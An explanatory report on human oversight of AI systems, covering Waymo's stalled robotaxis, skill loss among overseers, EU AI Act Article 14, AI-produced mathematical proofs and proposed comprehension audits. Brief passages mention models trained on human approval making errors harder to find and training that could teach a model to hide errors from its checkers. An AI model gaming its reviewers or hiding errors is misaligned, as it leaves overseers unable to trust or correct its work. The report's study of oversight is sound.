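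San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. The line that emergency workers use to reach Waymo staff was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency workers once spent 53 minutes on hold before they reached anyone at the company.

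The usual ratio of cars to agents is a poor guide to a day like this. If 829 cars asked at the same moment and 70 agents took 30 seconds over each request, the last car would wait about six minutes, even with every Waymo agent in the world working on San Francisco. The queue formula above assumes that requests arrive independently, but a power cut makes them arrive together. Cars can also block one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, agents who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear a jam in which one car has to move before the next can.

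Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo has said it adopted the confirmation requests out of caution when it began operating and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and it receives an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. This effectively raises the threshold for sending a request when many cars are sending them, much as the model of shared attention by Wang and colleagues would suggest. It also leaves more decisions to the cars in conditions where Waymo once wanted a person to check.

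### Does supervising an agent erode the skill it requires?

Waymo's agents hold driving licences, and many of the expert users in Anthropic's data presumably learned their trade before coding agents existed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such expertise may not last. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is currently happening, but still has to step in when the machine fails, which is when skill and knowledge matter most.

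Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Experts lose practice, and beginners may never acquire the skill. They add that the damage could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, they will train the next model to produce whatever tired reviewers accept. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's approval made errors harder to find, shows that one part of this loop is realistic.

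The paper makes an argument and contains no measurements of its own. It cites reports of lost skill and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI systems, developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The connectivity evidence concerns what happens during a task, so it does not show that anyone lost a skill. Anthropic's expertise study found that people who knew less got worse results, but it does not show whether using Claude reduces skill, because it did not measure what the same people could do without Claude before and after months of using it.

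Mitchell and colleagues argue that we cannot assume people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it does not show how much skill people lose. The rise in interruptions among experienced users of Claude Code is some evidence that they have not all become passive, although it comes from software, where failures are relatively easy to see.

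Several of the proposed remedies would also produce the missing evidence. Organisations could have staff regularly do the work without AI, which would preserve their skill and reveal whether it was declining. They could plant known errors in an agent's output and use the share a reviewer catches to decide when that reviewer needs a break, though this is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the agent's, but the heart-sound experiment found no benefit from this, so it needs testing in each setting before anyone relies on it.

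### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, explain, its purpose is to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. In the summary by Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to:

- monitor the system for anomalies
- interpret its output
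- stay alert to automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, adds that the person must have the competence, training and authority for the job, and says most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. McClune complains that nobody has specified how companies should meet the requirement or who the overseer should be. As an example of what can go wrong, McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having an AI system do the grading.

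People who can override a system do not always do so. Claude Code users can refuse a permission prompt, and the testers who approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands could have refused them too. Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the demands of oversight at each decision.

Gaube and colleagues try to fill this gap by setting out what effective oversight depends on. Overseers need knowledge and skill suited to the task, enough time, and information about what the system is doing and how uncertain its outputs are. They also need clear responsibilities and the power to change the outcome. If they lack that power, a company can hold them responsible for harm they could not prevent, while appearing to have the system under human control.

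Some people correct individual outputs, while others watch how the system performs over many cases and can redesign it or change how people use it. During the San Francisco power cut, a human agent answering one car after another could handle each request correctly and still be unable to stop the backlog. Stopping it required someone who could see the total number of requests and had the authority to suspend the service.

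## Case reports: what experts contribute as AI systems grow stronger

Article 14 assumes that a person can understand an AI system's work well enough to overrule it. This is harder when the system is better at the job than the person. The board game Go was an early case.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its training. AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong players from about 30 million positions in their games, until it could predict their next move 57 percent of the time. It then improved by playing against itself.

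Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules and let it start with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was a weaker player.

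Go has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate any line of moves. It can also count the board at the end to determine who won, so no expert has to judge the play. People still chose the game and designed the learning method, but the program no longer needed human knowledge of how to play well.

Most work lacks these conditions. The checkout agent could learn the discount rule in a simulated shop only if someone had already put the rule into the simulation. The espresso robots of Amin and colleagues practised by themselves, but people had to label each attempt as a success or a failure. Mathematics is closer to Go, because a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. But Lean cannot determine which theorems are worth proving or whether a formal theorem means what its author intended.

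### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A well-chosen square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

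OpenAI's staff chose the problem only as part of a collection of Erdős's problems on which they were testing the model. Alon, Bloom and colleagues report in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then used another OpenAI system to improve the writing. The model's argument replaces the grid with points built from more complicated number systems. Much of the necessary theory was already in print.

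The nine outside mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* did not all check the same things. Daniel Litt, who knows the relevant number theory, was soon convinced that the proof was correct. Timothy Gowers lacked the background for a detailed assessment and wrote instead about what the result implies for AI. Victor Wang thought that checking went smoothly because the simplified argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

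The mathematicians also improved the proof. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that one prime number could do a job for which the model had used many. The original proof gave no value for δ. The simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and a refinement by Sawin raises this to 0.014. In the simplified version, the number of points n must have about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the factor n^δ reaches 2, whereas in Sawin's refinement n itself only has to be about 3 × 10²¹.

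Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, which offers one way to judge how much the model contributed that people could not. For this proof, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction", and Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the mathematicians who worked on the model's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one. But they had no particular reason to look, since most experts believed the conjecture.

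Jacob Tsimerman, who briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed, is more cautious and warns that a finished proof always looks easier than it was. Nobody can now test Wood's claim, because every expert knows the answer. But the two views are compatible if the model's main advantage was that it kept working on an approach that experts considered unpromising.

### An algorithm found with no human input

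3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, any method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

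An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens (the units of text a model produces) and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The provenance statement does not include who chose the problem, so "no human input" applies only to the search for the algorithm.

AI systems also did much of the checking. Lean verified the formal proof, but a person or program still has to compare it with the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI models made this comparison and that other copies of the same models reviewed the Lean proof. Copies of a model may miss the same errors, just as two debaters who share a mistaken belief can agree on a wrong answer.

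People also contributed simpler proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted them within days. These proofs were a real addition because, according to the label on Anthropic's paper, humans understand "some parts" of it.

### Is it really Yang–Mills theory?

Pure Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. An OpenAI model proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts OpenAI released that October "raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

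In early November, five physicists and mathematicians reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. A computer can check whether such a proof is valid, but not whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced.

Douglas and colleagues reported in their 25 November statement that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The experts had not found the proof themselves, but they had to know what makes something Yang–Mills theory to write those tests.

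They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. Wood had made a similar complaint about the unit distance proof. When a mathematician doesn't cite a related paper, colleagues usually assume the mathematician hadn't read it. That assumption fails for a model, which has in some sense seen nearly everything. Missing citations make the human share of the ideas look smaller than it was.

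### Unrecorded failures and disputed credit

Reports like these do not give a success rate. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models through entire lists of problems. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how many Erdős problems it had tried or how many the model had solved. An expert deciding how carefully to read the next proof would want to know whether ten published proofs came from 20 attempts or 1,000. Wood adds that it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

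A few records include failed attempts. OpenAI published its attempts at all ten of the research-level problems that experts set for the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct, and that experts rejected one that the company had been confident in. That error is useful evidence that would have stayed hidden if OpenAI had published only the attempts that held up under review.

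Anthropic also gave an unusually detailed account of a result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. After Sumner told it to try again, about 60 copies of Claude worked together for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new lower bound related to it.

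Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going". These took no mathematical expertise, but without them the project would probably have ended after the first 650 ideas. Claude checked 54 papers to see whether the result was new and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work. A record of only the mathematical ideas would show almost no human contribution.

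Credit is even harder to assign for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the company began work on 1 September 2026 after hearing a rumour that it later linked to work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Its agents reached a proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. Across all the problems they attempted, the agents produced about 300 billion output tokens, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates.

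Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to a neglected part of the problem after learning of the pair's work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations about the proof's origins. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the rumour may have helped, because news that someone is making progress suggests that a problem can be solved, and knowing where to look is valuable when so much computing is at stake.

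### When the expert's answer is wrong

In these cases, experts judged whether the model was right. Sometimes a model's result shows that experts were wrong. The unit distance proof overturned a conjecture that most experts had believed for decades. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Litt suggests that people working on such problems may have settled on a wrong belief, or may not know the area of mathematics needed for the solution.

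Experts' mistakes in a test's reference answers limit what the test can measure. Suppose three of 50 reference answers are wrong. A model that solves every problem correctly scores 94 percent, while one that repeats the experts' errors scores 100. If developers used the same answers as a training reward, they would teach the model those errors. Mathematicians could settle the unit distance question by checking the proof, but there may be no similar way to settle a disagreement about a business plan or a medical judgement.

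A correct answer can also give experts less than they hoped for. In the *Remarks*, Thomas Bloom asks whether an AI-generated proof teaches anything new about its problem. His answer for the unit distance proof is "a moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory has more to offer such questions than specialists suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. An automated check of the proof's validity could not have shown how much it taught.

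### Writing the problems and the grading criteria

If experts cannot easily improve a model's answers, they may still be able to specify what a good answer contains. Companies rarely publish the training material they pay experts to write, so the best public evidence comes from tests built the same way.

For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. An answer could gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose points for recommending a dangerous dose. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, and a language model applied them. A written criterion can be used to score every later attempt at the same question, including the millions that a model might make in training, whereas a physician's judgment of one answer applies only to that answer.

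The researchers also asked physicians to improve answers that models had already written. The physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models, but on average not those from April 2025 models. The criteria they had supplied in advance, like the shop manager's correctly priced baskets, still distinguished good answers from bad ones.

Written criteria have the same weakness that Wen and colleagues found in simple software tests. A model trained on them learns to satisfy what the experts wrote down, so someone has to notice what the experts left out. The criteria also have to come from experts, and companies cannot assume that they do, because contractors have lost their jobs for having an AI system do their grading.

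Writing hard problems now takes experts for similar reasons. The value of First Proof depended on specialists who could write research-level problems and judge the attempted solutions. As models improve, fewer people will probably be able to do either.

### From checking proofs to understanding them

Lean now does much of the work of finding errors in proofs, but people still have other questions to answer, including whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. The mathematics blog Xena gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts that version as a properly written statement, although it will never accept a proof of it.

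An expert can spot this mistake at once, but other statements are far longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's standard library. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those (13 percent), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

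A correct proof of the right theorem can still be nearly useless to other mathematicians. Buckmaster told Scientific American that Lean had verified a proof from the pair's own work with language models, but that the models' English explanation was barely readable. The two mathematicians began working through it step by step to rewrite it for others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has reached a similar stage. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its library have full confidence in the result, while explaining the argument remains a separate task.

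Wood argues that mathematicians urgently need to plan how to preserve a high level of human understanding as they make more use of AI.

### How a comprehension audit would work

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose requiring companies that develop AI to show that their staff understand what they build. They argue that there will be too much AI-written work for people to review long before the work is too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the work, and the person can do this without understanding the result.

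Under the proposal, independent auditors would spend months inside a company and test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it.

1. The auditors follow experiments, code changes and planned releases. They choose some work at random and some because it is important or shows signs of little human review.
2. They study the design, code and results without telling the team, and prepare questions.
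3. They notify the team and hold a meeting soon afterwards, so that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask how the work functions, why the team made its main choices and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after approving the work.
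5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. One critical gap in a central part of the work is enough to fail.
6. After a fail, the company pauses the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cost a team its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place meanwhile.

For each important aspect, at least one team member must be able to answer questions. The team needs to understand the design, the software and the research process thoroughly, and to know the findings well. Failing should not affect anyone's performance review, since people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

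Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits a company needs for a given chance of finding at least one failure.

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

Seventeen audits every three months would therefore almost certainly reveal that a team did not understand 25 percent of its work. If the share were 5 percent, 17 audits would miss the problem about 42 percent of the time. Random audits are also much better at detecting a general decline than at stopping a particular mistake. If a company completed 1,000 pieces of work and its staff did not understand 250 of them, 17 audits would catch about four of the 250.

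The proposal's one large exception is that nobody has to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field as a whole understands. Every team would fail under a stricter rule, because researchers cannot yet trace most behaviour to its causes. But the exception means a team could pass by explaining its code, data and results perfectly, even if training had taught the model to hide errors from its checkers. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat audits as a complement to technical safeguards against untrustworthy models.

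Size is another difficulty. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code ran to 13 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 450 working days. Auditors would ask only about the design and the key parts, so a team could prepare for their questions from a good summary, which an AI system would probably write.

No company has published results from such an audit, so nobody knows whether 90 minutes of questions can distinguish a team that understands the work from one that only knows a summary of it. Researchers could find out by planting faults in some of the work beforehand and checking whether the teams that pass the audit are also the ones that find the faults.
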